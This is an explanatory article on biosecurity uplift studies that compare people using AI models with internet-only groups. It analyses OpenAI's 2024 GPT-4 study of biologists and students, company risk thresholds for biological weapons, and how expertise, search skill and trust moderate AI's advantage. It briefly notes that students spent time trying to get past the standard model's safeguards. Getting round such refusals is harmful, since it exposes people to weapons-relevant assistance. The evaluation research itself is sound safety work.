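# Search skill and domain expertise as moderators of AI advantage over internet search

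## What uplift studies compare and why participants' expertise matters

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a set of tasks. Researchers give one group of participants an AI model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare their scores on the same tasks. The uplift is how much better the group with the model does. In biology, researchers run these studies mainly because of concern that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude could help someone make a biological weapon. The tasks range from written questions to hands-on laboratory work. Scores on written questions measure what participants could find out and write down, but not what they could do in a laboratory.

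Researchers call the groups in such an experiment arms. Participants in the AI arm can use both the model and the internet, while those in the internet-only arm, the control group, can search the web but not use AI models. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI used this design with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and offered half of each group GPT-4, then its leading language model. The internet-only participants could consult databases, articles, search engines and their own memory. They were disqualified if they used any generative AI, including the AI answers built into some search engines.

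If the control group had no resources at all, almost any source of information would look powerful. Even a decent textbook would show a large uplift over memory. By 2024 testers at several organisations had got language models to produce sensitive biological information, but OpenAI pointed out that this didn't establish whether the models made the information easier to get than the internet did. After the study, its own staff thought the web held more dangerous material than they had realised. A model can therefore give an accurate and alarming answer without providing any uplift, if the person asking would have quickly found the same information online.

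A model may raise scores without adding any fact that isn't already public, because it spares people the work of finding pages, judging them and combining the information. That work takes skill, which varies between people. The internet-only score therefore partly measures how well participants search, and the uplift, which is measured from that score, also depends on their search skill.

Researchers assign participants to the arms at random. If participants chose for themselves, the AI arm might attract keen chatbot users, or perhaps people who felt unsure of their biology, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of those differences. With random assignment, the arms still differ slightly in knowledge, age, patience and other traits, including unmeasured ones, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap in scores chance is likely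 to produce. A gap well beyond that is due to the model.

Strictly, an uplift study measures the effect of having the model available, whether or not participants use it. OpenAI told participants in its AI arm to use whatever sources they found most helpful, and some never sent GPT-4 a message. Their scores still count towards the AI arm. Excluding them would undo the randomisation, because people who ignore a model are unlikely to be a random sample of those who have it.

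An automated benchmark puts fixed questions to a model and checks the answers against a key. OpenAI preferred human participants because they can adapt the questions, correct the model's mistakes and follow up, and may get better information that way. But the score then depends on the person as well as the model, so a different person might get a different score from the same model. A moderator is a participant trait that affects the size of the uplift. Expertise in biology and search skill are two possible moderators.

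### Three questions about one table

Suppose a study recruits novices, who have little or no training in the biology tested, and experts, who have a doctorate or comparable training. Researchers randomly split each group between the two arms. The average scores below, out of 100, are invented.

| | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 30 | 50 |
| Experts | 60 | 70 |

The uplift is 20 points for novices and 10 for experts. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction effect, which here is 20 − 10 = 10 points in the novices' favour. It is a difference of differences. An interaction effect of zero would mean that the model helped both groups equally, and a negative one that it helped experts more. (The pooled effect, the average uplift over everybody, would be 15 points if the groups were the same size, which is true of neither group.)

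The question of whether AI "helps novices most" can mean three things. The first is whether novices gain more than experts, and in the table they do, by 20 points to 10. The second is whether novices with AI match experts without it, and they don't, since they reach 50 and the experts reach 60. The third is which group ends highest once everyone has AI, and that is the experts, at 70. It would therefore be accurate to report either that AI helps novices twice as much as experts or that it fails to bring novices up to expert level.

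Whether novices or experts gain more from AI depends on all four scores. Whether novices with AI catch up with unaided experts depends only on the novices' AI score and the experts' internet-only score, so one answer can change without the other. If the experts' AI score rises from 70 to 90, their uplift becomes 30 points and they gain more than novices, but the catch-up comparison does not change. If the novices' AI score then rises from 50 to 65, they overtake the unaided experts, and their uplift of 35 points slightly exceeds the experts' 30. If the experts' AI score then rises to 100, experts again gain more, although novices with AI still score above the unaided experts.

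To work out what a study has to report, let *G* be the gap between experts and novices in the internet-only arm, *U* the novices' uplift, and *I* the interaction effect, which is positive when novices gain more than experts.

- Novices with AI reach unaided experts when *U* is at least *G*.
- The gap between the groups when both have AI is *G* − *I*, so novices draw level with experts who also have AI only when *I* is at least *G*.

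In the table, *G* is 30, *U* is 20 and *I* is 10. Novices fall short on both counts, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. A paper that reports only the interaction effect ("novices gained 10 points more") omits the number needed to answer the other two questions.

Real data can show the same split. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 brought the students up to the expert baseline on two of the five tasks, but the experts' accuracy rose more on average. Neither group's accuracy gain was statistically significant.

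The evidence for the three answers is not equally strong, because researchers can randomly assign access to the model but not expertise. Random assignment within each group means that the novices' 20-point uplift and the experts' 10-point uplift are both effects of the model. Comparisons between the groups are weaker evidence. Experts are usually older than novices and may differ in how much they use chatbots or how hard they try, so an interaction effect shows that the groups responded differently but not that biology training is the reason. The catch-up comparison, which sets novices in one arm against experts in the other, also depends heavily on which experts the researchers recruited, since a biologist working outside her specialty is easier to match than one working within it.

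### Company thresholds for novices and experts

Risk depends less on the size of a gain than on the level of ability people reach. Suppose that someone needs a score of 65 in the table to carry out the task in practice. An average novice gains 20 points and still falls short, while an average expert gains only 10 and reaches the threshold. If the threshold were 45, the novices would cross it instead. That would be a different kind of danger, because far more people have a basic technical education than a doctorate in biology. Helping novices increases the number of people who could do harm, while helping experts may increase the amount of harm that anyone could do.

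The two companies that have published most on the subject base their risk thresholds on this division between novices and experts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that ties its safeguards to what its models can do, sets two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to equipment, it could complete the production cycle of a regulated or novel threat with no human involved. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

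Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a similar pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, a model crosses the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold covers new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. This means that a well-resourced team could use the model to accomplish what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic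 (2026) revised this threshold in May, so it assessed earlier models against different wording.

Both companies' lower thresholds concern the novices' row of the table, specifically how much the model adds and whether the result is enough, and neither mentions experts. Anthropic's higher threshold is closer to the catch-up question, but at a higher level of expertise. The team it describes may already include people with recent doctorates from leading programmes, who would count as experts in most uplift studies. The threshold depends on whether such people with AI can match the rare specialist without it. OpenAI's Critical level depends on how far an expert with AI can get.

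None of the four definitions includes the interaction effect, but it matters because few studies can recruit participants at every level of training. If uplift were the same at every level, a company could apply results from doctoral biologists to novices, and vice versa. But if uplift varies with training, a reassuring result from one group is weak evidence about whether the threshold written for the other has been met.

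OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. For its High level, OpenAI measures help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For CB-2, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An internet-only arm in a trial run today matches neither exactly, because its participants search today's web but are not allowed to use the 2023 models.

Both companies treat current models as having passed the novice threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach High, and Fortune (2025) explained the concern as "novice uplift". OpenAI soon applied the rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help of this kind. It then applied the rating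 to the reasoning model in GPT-5. Both decisions were precautionary and were not based on a trial in which novices succeeded. The Critical rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is for cybersecurity, not biology.

Anthropic has judged several models in a row to be CB-1 but not CB-2, and has become less certain about CB-2. In June 2026 it called the decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon but could not replace rare expert talent.

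The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are one underlying model, and Fable has the strong biology safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone. Anthropic again decided that the model did not reach CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the decision.

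The results he quotes come from an exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The first two findings, which suggest large uplift for skilled people, are participants' and graders' guesses about what the participants would have managed without the model. A study with an internet-only arm instead scores the work people produce without it.

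## OpenAI's 2024 study of PhD biologists and students

OpenAI set experts and students the same tasks and randomised each cohort separately, so the study can compare how much each group's scores differed with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by more than three times as much as the students'. However, the experts used a different version of GPT-4, which answered dangerous questions instead of refusing them. Because the study can't separate the effect of that version from the effect of expertise, the experts' larger gain isn't clear evidence that people need expertise to benefit from AI.

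### Participants, tasks and scoring

The 50 experts had doctorates and professional experience in biology laboratories. The 50 students needed only one university-level biology course to qualify. Random assignment put 25 people in each of four groups:

| | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25 people | 25 people with research-only GPT-4 |
| Students | 25 people | 25 people with standard GPT-4 |

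OpenAI limited the study to 100 people because of cost and time, and because every run of such a study teaches more people about biological threats. All participants were US citizens or permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement.

Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every participant did all five, in random order so that practice wouldn't favour any one task. Each task concerned a different agent and process, to stop participants from combining their answers into one plan. Matthew Walsh's (2024) review of the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* incorrectly describes it as using a single scenario.

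All participants, including those in the internet-only arm, received training in using language models. They learned, for example, to ask a model for evidence and to watch for invented facts, and they had time to practise. They then worked alone in live, proctored sessions of up to five hours. The median participant finished in about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time.

OpenAI measured five outcomes. Accuracy, scored from 1 to 10, was meant to capture whether an answer included all the key steps of the task. Completeness, on the same scale, covered the practical details needed to carry those steps out, which experienced people often know but don't write down. OpenAI also scored innovation, meaning new approaches to the task, and recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants thought it was.

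For the first three outcomes, a virologist with more than ten years' experience assessing such threats scored the answers against a detailed rubric. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a language model checked them again. The human graders didn't know which answers came from people with GPT-4, though they may sometimes have guessed because those answers tended to be longer.

A participant who missed a basic step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, because in practice the failure would have stopped the work there. As Walsh points out, someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who had found nothing correct. This probably made the scores noisier. It also means a model could raise a person's score a lot by supplying just one early step they would otherwise have missed.

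### Uplift in each cohort

Mean scores for accuracy and completeness rose in both cohorts:

| Rise in mean score with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The other three outcomes differed little between the groups. Innovation scores were low in every group, perhaps because participants preferred well-known methods that they expected to work. GPT-4 didn't save time, and each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average. Participants with the model also didn't find the tasks clearly easier.

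OpenAI cautioned that the gain in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down rather than how much they found out. Language models write long, detailed answers, while a person searching the web may recognise that a detail matters and still not record it. This could also distort the comparison between cohorts, because the experts' version of GPT-4 wrote more. In one example that OpenAI examined, it listed 18 items and the standard version listed 10.

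GPT-4 brought students up to the expert baseline on two tasks, magnification and formulation. Unaided experts were probably not far ahead of unaided students on these tasks. Students' mean rise of 0.25 over five tasks is 1.25 points in total, so unless they lost ground on another task, the two gaps can't have added up to much more than that. The result is therefore little evidence of whether GPT-4 could close a large gap.

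### The corrected tests and the footnote

OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the two arms. It ran a separate t-test for each outcome, on each task, in each cohort. A t-test measures the gap between two averages against the spread of individual scores. OpenAI got the same result with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses the ranking of scores instead of their averages.

Five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. If there were no real effects, 50 tests at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would produce two or three false positives on average. OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If the correction covers all 50, the threshold becomes 0.001.

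The correction can roughly double the difference needed for significance. In a one-sided test, the kind OpenAI used, the average scores of two groups of 25 must differ by about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant at the 0.05 level, and by about 0.92 at the 0.001 level. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.) OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects.

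According to a footnote, "this difference would be statistically significant" if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. It is unclear whether "this difference" means the experts' uplift or the uplift of all participants combined, because the footnote is attached to a sentence about both cohorts.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought the footnote undermined the reassuring headline. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is for researchers who try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then report whichever one is significant. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis from the start, that a language model makes people more accurate, and needed only one test of it. He also complained that the company gave neither the p value for the result in the footnote nor the name of the test.

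Marcus has the better argument on the main question. Whether GPT-4 helps people overall is one question, and splitting it into dozens of small tests makes a real effect easy to miss. His case would be even stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, and he wanted a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test. Walsh writes that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant", but the footnote supports this only for total accuracy.

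OpenAI itself had doubts about significance testing. The standard methods mainly guard against reporting effects that don't exist, but missing a real effect may be much worse in a study meant to give early warning of a dangerous model.

These results don't establish whether experts gained more than students, because each of OpenAI's tests compared people who had GPT-4 with people in the same cohort who didn't. Even if the uplift was significant for experts and not for students, the difference between the two uplifts would still be untested.

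### High scores

An average can rise because many people do slightly better or because a few do much better, and the second may matter more for risk. OpenAI counted how many participants scored 8 or more for accuracy, which it treated as a level of concern, although strictly only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the task. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task. OpenAI tested the difference on each task with Barnard's exact test, which compares two proportions and suits small groups, and found that none were significant.

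OpenAI also counted how many of the five tasks each person passed, and tried other thresholds for passing. Outside the ideation task, hardly anyone scored 9 or 10, so those thresholds were of little use. At 7 and at 8, experts with GPT-4 passed more tasks than experts without it. The differences were not statistically significant, but OpenAI called the effect sizes moderately large.

Marcus found these counts more worrying than the averages. On the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is a fourfold difference, but only five experts reached 8 in total. If the same five would have done so in either arm, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 arm about 17% of the time.

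He also noted that the experts' counts favoured GPT-4 on all five tasks, and that five coin flips have only a 1 in 32 chance of all landing heads. However, the five results are not independent in the way coin flips are, because the same 50 experts did every task. A few unusually strong biologists in the GPT-4 arm could have raised its counts on all five.

Marcus concluded from the same counts that non-experts were the smaller worry, because few of them reached the threshold, while experts seemed to benefit. The study's design can't support that conclusion.

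### Why the 0.63 points are not an effect of expertise

The AI advantage in accuracy was 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, so the interaction effect is 0.63 points in the experts' favour. This estimate is imprecise because each group had only 25 people, and detecting a true difference of this size would probably take far more than 100 people. The main problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that every expert in the AI arm had one version of GPT-4 and every student had another.

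The missing piece is how much the experts would have gained from the standard version. Call that unknown uplift *X*. The gap between the cohorts then has two parts:

0.63 = (0.88 − *X*) + (*X* − 0.25)

The first bracket is how much more experts gained from using the research-only version instead of the standard one. The second is how much more experts than students would have gained from the same standard model, and only this part could be an effect of expertise. If *X* were 0.70, the research-only version would account for 0.18 points and the difference between the cohorts for 0.45. If *X* were 0.25, the version would account for the whole difference in gains. If *X* were 0.10, students would have gained more than experts from the same model. The study had no experts with the standard version and no students with the research-only one, so its data can't be used to determine which of these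 values is closest.

Each cohort's uplift is still a fair estimate, within the limits of a small sample, but the two cohorts used different models.

OpenAI gave the experts a research-only version of the model because it wanted to measure everything the model could contribute, which refusals would have hidden. It considered this version too sensitive for anyone outside the vetted expert cohort. It also expected the version to help experts who were less used to chatbots.

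It is hard to judge how much the difference mattered. OpenAI searched the conversations for the wording of refusals and found it in 30 student conversations (about 10%) and 3 expert conversations (about 1%). OpenAI also used GPT-4 to look for refusals and errors, which gave a smaller contrast, with 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. Both counts include some technical faults, such as dropped connections, that looked like refusals in the records.

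Twenty-five students doing five tasks each produced 125 scores, so a shortfall of 0.63 points per score comes to about 79 points. If the 30 student conversations with refusals caused all of it, each would have lowered the student's score by about 2.6 points on a ten-point task. That's possible under a rubric in which one missing step can cancel several later ones, but the drop is large enough that refusals alone probably don't explain the whole gap.

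The research-only version differed in other ways, though. It wrote longer lists, gave more figures, and would cite sources with web addresses, some of which it had made up. OpenAI also noticed that the students spent a good deal of time trying to get past the standard model's safeguards, and a count of refusals doesn't measure that lost time.

OpenAI suggested that its use of the research-only model might help explain why its conclusions differed from those of a similar study just published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the RAND study, language models gave teams no significant advantage in planning. OpenAI also cited its larger sample, different tasks and different scoring as possible explanations. The choice of model could also account for a difference between the two cohorts in OpenAI's study.

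The cohorts also differed in how often they used language models. About half of the students used them every day, while very few experts did. If practice with chatbots helps, the students had an advantage, yet the experts still gained more. OpenAI found no effect of earlier use on accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule one out.

The students, whose median age was 25, were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. The study therefore compared people with a lot of biology training to people with a fair amount, and it provides little evidence about novices with none.

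Supervision was stricter for the experts. They worked on site without their phones, and a proctor in the room watched their screens for breaches of the rules. The students' sessions also had proctors, but OpenAI describes these extra measures only for the experts. There is no evidence that students in the internet-only arm secretly used a chatbot, but if some had, their scores would have risen. That would have reduced the students' measured uplift and made the experts' uplift look larger by comparison.

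OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two cohorts because the student sample was unrepresentative. It listed the students' trouble with safeguards as a separate limitation. This second problem is more serious for anyone interested in expertise, because even a representative sample of students would have been using a different model from the PhD biologists.

Later that year, OpenAI ran a biology test that could separate the effect of expertise from that of the model version. As the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes, OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the newer GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o, which allows comparison of experts and novices who had the same model. However, OpenAI published the pass rates only as a chart, and its description leaves unclear whether people with the model could also search the web.

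The 2024 study does at least describe both versions and count the refusals, so readers can see the problem. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, a developer's report must state which safeguards were active during each test and, where relevant, should disclose how far refusals affected the results.

### What participants did with the model

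OpenAI also recorded the web pages that participants opened and the messages they sent to GPT-4. In both cohorts, people with the model opened fewer pages per question, so GPT-4 replaced some of their searching. The uplift is therefore what people gained from the model minus whatever they would have found on the pages they no longer opened.

Students often seemed to send more messages than experts. They may have relied on the model more or been used to chatting with one. But some of the extra messages might be due to the model version rather than students' habits, because a student who met a refusal might have sent several more messages to get an answer.

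Experts asked more detailed questions than students in a sample of only 10 responses from each cohort. This doesn't show that the detailed questions led to better answers.

Some participants never messaged GPT-4, while others in each cohort used it without opening any web pages. OpenAI let participants choose whether to use GPT-4, the web or both because people outside a study would have the same choice. It noted that if some participants ignored GPT-4 when it would have helped, the results may understate what the model could do.

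The study can't show whether search skill affects uplift, because OpenAI did not score that skill separately. Page counts from the logs are not a good substitute, because in the AI arm they are a post-treatment variable. They were measured after participants learned their arm, and the assignment may have changed them. A participant might open few pages because she searches efficiently or because GPT-4 has already answered her question.

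### A result about a 2023 model

The students' model was equivalent to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. For security reasons, OpenAI ran both versions without tools, so neither could browse the web or analyse data. Participants had to look things up themselves and move information between the browser and the chat. OpenAI warned that adding tools could make the model considerably more useful.

The study's small uplifts therefore apply to older models and are no guide to current ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with a choice of several models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet. Evidence from practical work is less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial that lacked the power to detect significant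 effects because so few participants completed the tasks.

Researchers still cite the 2024 result, usually in shortened form. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes it as "at most a mild, non-significant uplift" among 100 participants. A comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the 50 experts and 50 students separately but gives one finding for all of them. Both summaries match OpenAI's headline, but a single finding for all 100 people combines the effects of two different models. An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), labels the students "undergraduate", although OpenAI had cautioned that they probably did not represent undergraduate-level knowledge.

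## Why AI could help novices more, or experts more

OpenAI's 2024 study leaves open whether expertise makes AI more or less useful. Both are plausible, and the reasons for each can apply in the same study, because a model may do some of the work that novices are bad at while the rest of the task still depends on knowledge that only experts have.

### How steeply scores rise with expertise

Suppose researchers could measure expertise, *e*, on a scale that starts at 0 for a complete beginner. If the average score in each arm rises with expertise in a straight line, then:

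- internet-only score = *a*₀ + *b*₀*e*
- AI score = *a*₁ + *b*₁*e*

Each *a* is the score of a complete beginner, and each *b* is the slope, or the number of points that one more unit of expertise adds. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the uplift at any level of expertise:

uplift = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)*e*

Novices therefore gain more than experts if and only if *b*₁ is smaller than *b*₀, meaning expertise raises the score less steeply in the AI arm than in the internet-only arm. Everyone gains the same amount if the lines are parallel, and experts gain more if the AI line is steeper. If the lines are curved, the same rule applies to their average slopes between the two groups.

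In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without the assistant, more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than less educated ones. With it, the gap was only 0.139, so the less educated gained about 0.41 standard deviations more. This is only indirect evidence about biology, because the task needed no specialist knowledge and the control group was not assigned to use web search.

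The same equations work for search skill if *e* stands for how well someone searches. Search skill and expertise can also affect AI's advantage in opposite ways, because a model might make search skill matter less and knowledge of biology matter more. Such a model would help poor searchers most among people with the same training, and experts most among people who search equally well.

AI can narrow the gap between less and more educated users without helping either group. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) randomly gave 95 Americans either a chatbot running GPT-3.5 or a Google search tool. On a fact-checking task, scores rose with education among the Google users and stayed flat among the chatbot users, as they would if AI were an equaliser. However, the chatbot users did worse at every level of education, averaging 5.83 out of 10 against 8.37 for the Google users, and the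 least educated lost the least by using the chatbot.

### Replacing search skill and vocabulary

People searching the web have to turn a problem into keywords, and in a technical field the best keywords are often terms that a newcomer hasn't learned. A chatbot user can describe the problem in everyday language. This should help novices more, because experts already know the terms.

AI can also save people from breaking a question into parts. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. With a traditional search engine, people tend to look up one measurement of one car at a time and then do the arithmetic. Participants with an AI search tool sent fewer but more complex queries and finished sooner.

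AI sometimes replaces the skill of careful reading. When Xu and colleagues asked for the name and age of the first woman in space, Google's first result contained the answer, but participants often picked the wrong name from the article. Google users averaged 8.19 out of 10, while every chatbot user scored 10. Participants with doctorates did about equally well with either tool, so the chatbot mainly helped people who would otherwise have made mistakes.

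In biology, Zhang and colleagues found no uplift from AI for novices on the one task where they gave everyone the key paper. This fits the idea that much of AI's help is in finding information.

Finding information sooner is of limited use to people who can't tell whether it is correct. In the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, novices with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than internet-only novices but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The novices with AI also struggled to get accurate, specific answers from the models on one of the harder tasks.

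In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model tools for thinking as replacing the skill of carrying out a task. These tools may or may not make good judgement more valuable, but if they do, people with better judgement gain more from them.

### Asking better questions and catching errors

The wording of a question can change a chatbot's answer. Xu and colleagues gave participants a statement with the wrong dates for a 2009 climate conference. GPT-3.5 answered yes when the researchers asked whether the statement was true, but gave the right dates when they asked when the conference took place. About 71% of the chatbot users accepted the false statement. Someone who knows enough to doubt the dates is more likely to ask when the conference took place. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but users still have to supply the relevant details.

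Experts seem to write more specific questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, compared 1,198 questions users had asked a company's AI assistant. Expert users wrote longer sentences than intermediate users and used nearly twice as much of the product's technical vocabulary. In a small follow-up with 13 people, experts got 68% of exam questions right with the standard assistant, and novices got 49%. This doesn't show that experts gained more, because they would probably have scored higher without the assistant too.

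The Argentine experiment shows that more skilled people don't necessarily gain more from AI, even when they ask better questions. Cruces and colleagues found that both education groups sent about three messages on average. The more educated gave more detailed instructions, while the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text in full. The less educated gained more overall because the assistant did so much of the work they found difficult.

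Experts may benefit more from AI because they are better able to catch its errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals an AI agent and half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left. By default, the agent made up that record from the same data it then used for the predictions, which produced a high but meaningless accuracy score. Two of the eight experts realised their model was circular, and none of the 12 novices did.

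However, the novices finished more of the work. Half of them produced a complete working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts spent more of their time examining the data and the agent's output, and their work was somewhat more valid, earning 59% of the available marks against the novices' 50%. Which group appears to do better therefore depends on whether a study scores completeness or validity. Everyone had the agent, so these figures don't show how much either group gained from it, and the sample is too small to be conclusive.

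### How the scoring scale can distort gains

An expert who scores 90 out of 100 without AI can gain at most 10 points. If a novice gains 20 points on the same test, AI appears to help novices more, but a harder test might have shown the expert gaining just as much. The chatbot users' perfect scores on the question about the first woman in space have the same problem. Their line had to be flat because no one could score above 10.

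A ceiling effect can also hide a difference between groups. Xu and colleagues asked participants for five websites where they could book a flight between two cities, and Google users and chatbot users both averaged above 9.7 out of 10. When the researchers counted only links that led to the requested flight, the Google users scored 8.88 and the chatbot users 5.00. A ceiling is less likely to explain the narrower gap in the Argentine experiment, because only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated participants with AI reached the top scoring band.

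Floor effects tend to bias the comparison in favour of experts. If a task is so hard that novices fail with or without AI, their measured uplift is zero even if AI helped them complete most of it. In the laboratory trial, for example, almost nobody in either arm completed the core tasks, but novices with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

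People can lose some of a model's benefit by accepting its wrong answers or by rejecting its right ones. Suppose that the model is right with probability *p*. A user keeps a right answer with probability *k* and repairs a wrong one with probability *r*. The user's accuracy is then:

accuracy = *pk* + (1 − *p*)*r*

In the invented figures below, a trusting novice keeps 95% of right answers and corrects 10% of wrong ones. A doubting novice also corrects 10% but keeps only 70% of right answers. An expert keeps 95% and corrects 60%.

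| | Accuracy when the model is right 60% of the time | Accuracy when the model is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting novice | 61% | 91% |
| Doubting novice | 46% | 67% |
| Expert | 81% | 93% |

With the weaker model, the expert gains 20 points over the trusting novice by repairing errors. With the stronger model, the gain is only about 2 points because there are few errors left to repair. The doubting novice loses more from doubt as the model improves, 15 points with the weaker model and 24 with the stronger.

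There is evidence of both mistakes. Spatharioti and colleagues included a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5, the model behind their AI tool, tended to get wrong. Participants with the tool were about as accurate as those using ordinary search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Highlighting doubtful figures in colour helped them notice the errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that when people checked data an AI tool had extracted from documents, explanations written by a language model made them less likely to detect errors.

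Surveys also suggest that many people would skip checking AI output. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for literature reviews said they would trust its summaries without checking them. But stated trust predicts behavior poorly. Ma and colleagues found that participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their work, but the work was no better.

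In biology, novices may have lost more by relying too little on AI than by trusting it too much. On two of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, models working alone scored 0.492 and 0.605, while novices who could consult models scored 0.253 and 0.422. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Some of the gap may have arisen because the novices had several models to choose from and couldn't know which would score highest. On a third benchmark, novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model scored 0.211, though a few participants had found some of the questions online.

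Experts make both mistakes too. In the study by Ma and colleagues, three of the experts could not explain anything about the analysis they had produced, and one of them had let the agent do the whole analysis and run out of time to review it. An expert may also be quicker than a novice to dismiss a correct answer that conflicts with her own view.

### A task with three steps

An invented example shows how these mechanisms combine in a task where people must find the right information, understand it and check it. Each figure is the chance of getting a step right after succeeding at the earlier steps, so the chance of completing the task is the product of all three.

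| | Finding | Understanding | Checking | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Novices with AI | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Experts, internet only | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Experts with AI | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

AI helps novices far more than experts with finding and understanding, but novices' chance of succeeding at the whole task rises by 19 percentage points, while experts' rises by about 25. Novices gain more as a ratio, because their chance of success triples. Experts gain more percentage points because improving one step raises the chance of overall success more for people who are likely to succeed at the other steps. Even if AI had improved only finding, by 0.5 for novices and 0.2 for experts, novices would have gained 15 points and experts 16.

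Over-trust in AI also affects the result by lowering the novices' chance of checking correctly from 0.6 to 0.5. If that chance had stayed at 0.6, the two groups would have gained almost exactly the same amount.

Whether AI improves understanding, as the example assumes, probably depends on how people use it. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) found that people who studied a topic with ChatGPT averaged 11.62 on a later test, while those who used Google averaged 12.86. In the Argentine experiment, by contrast, the less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than their control group on follow-up questions they answered without it. Among all participants offered the assistant, those who got a lot of help from it and spent longer on the task did much better on these questions than those who got as much help but worked quickly.

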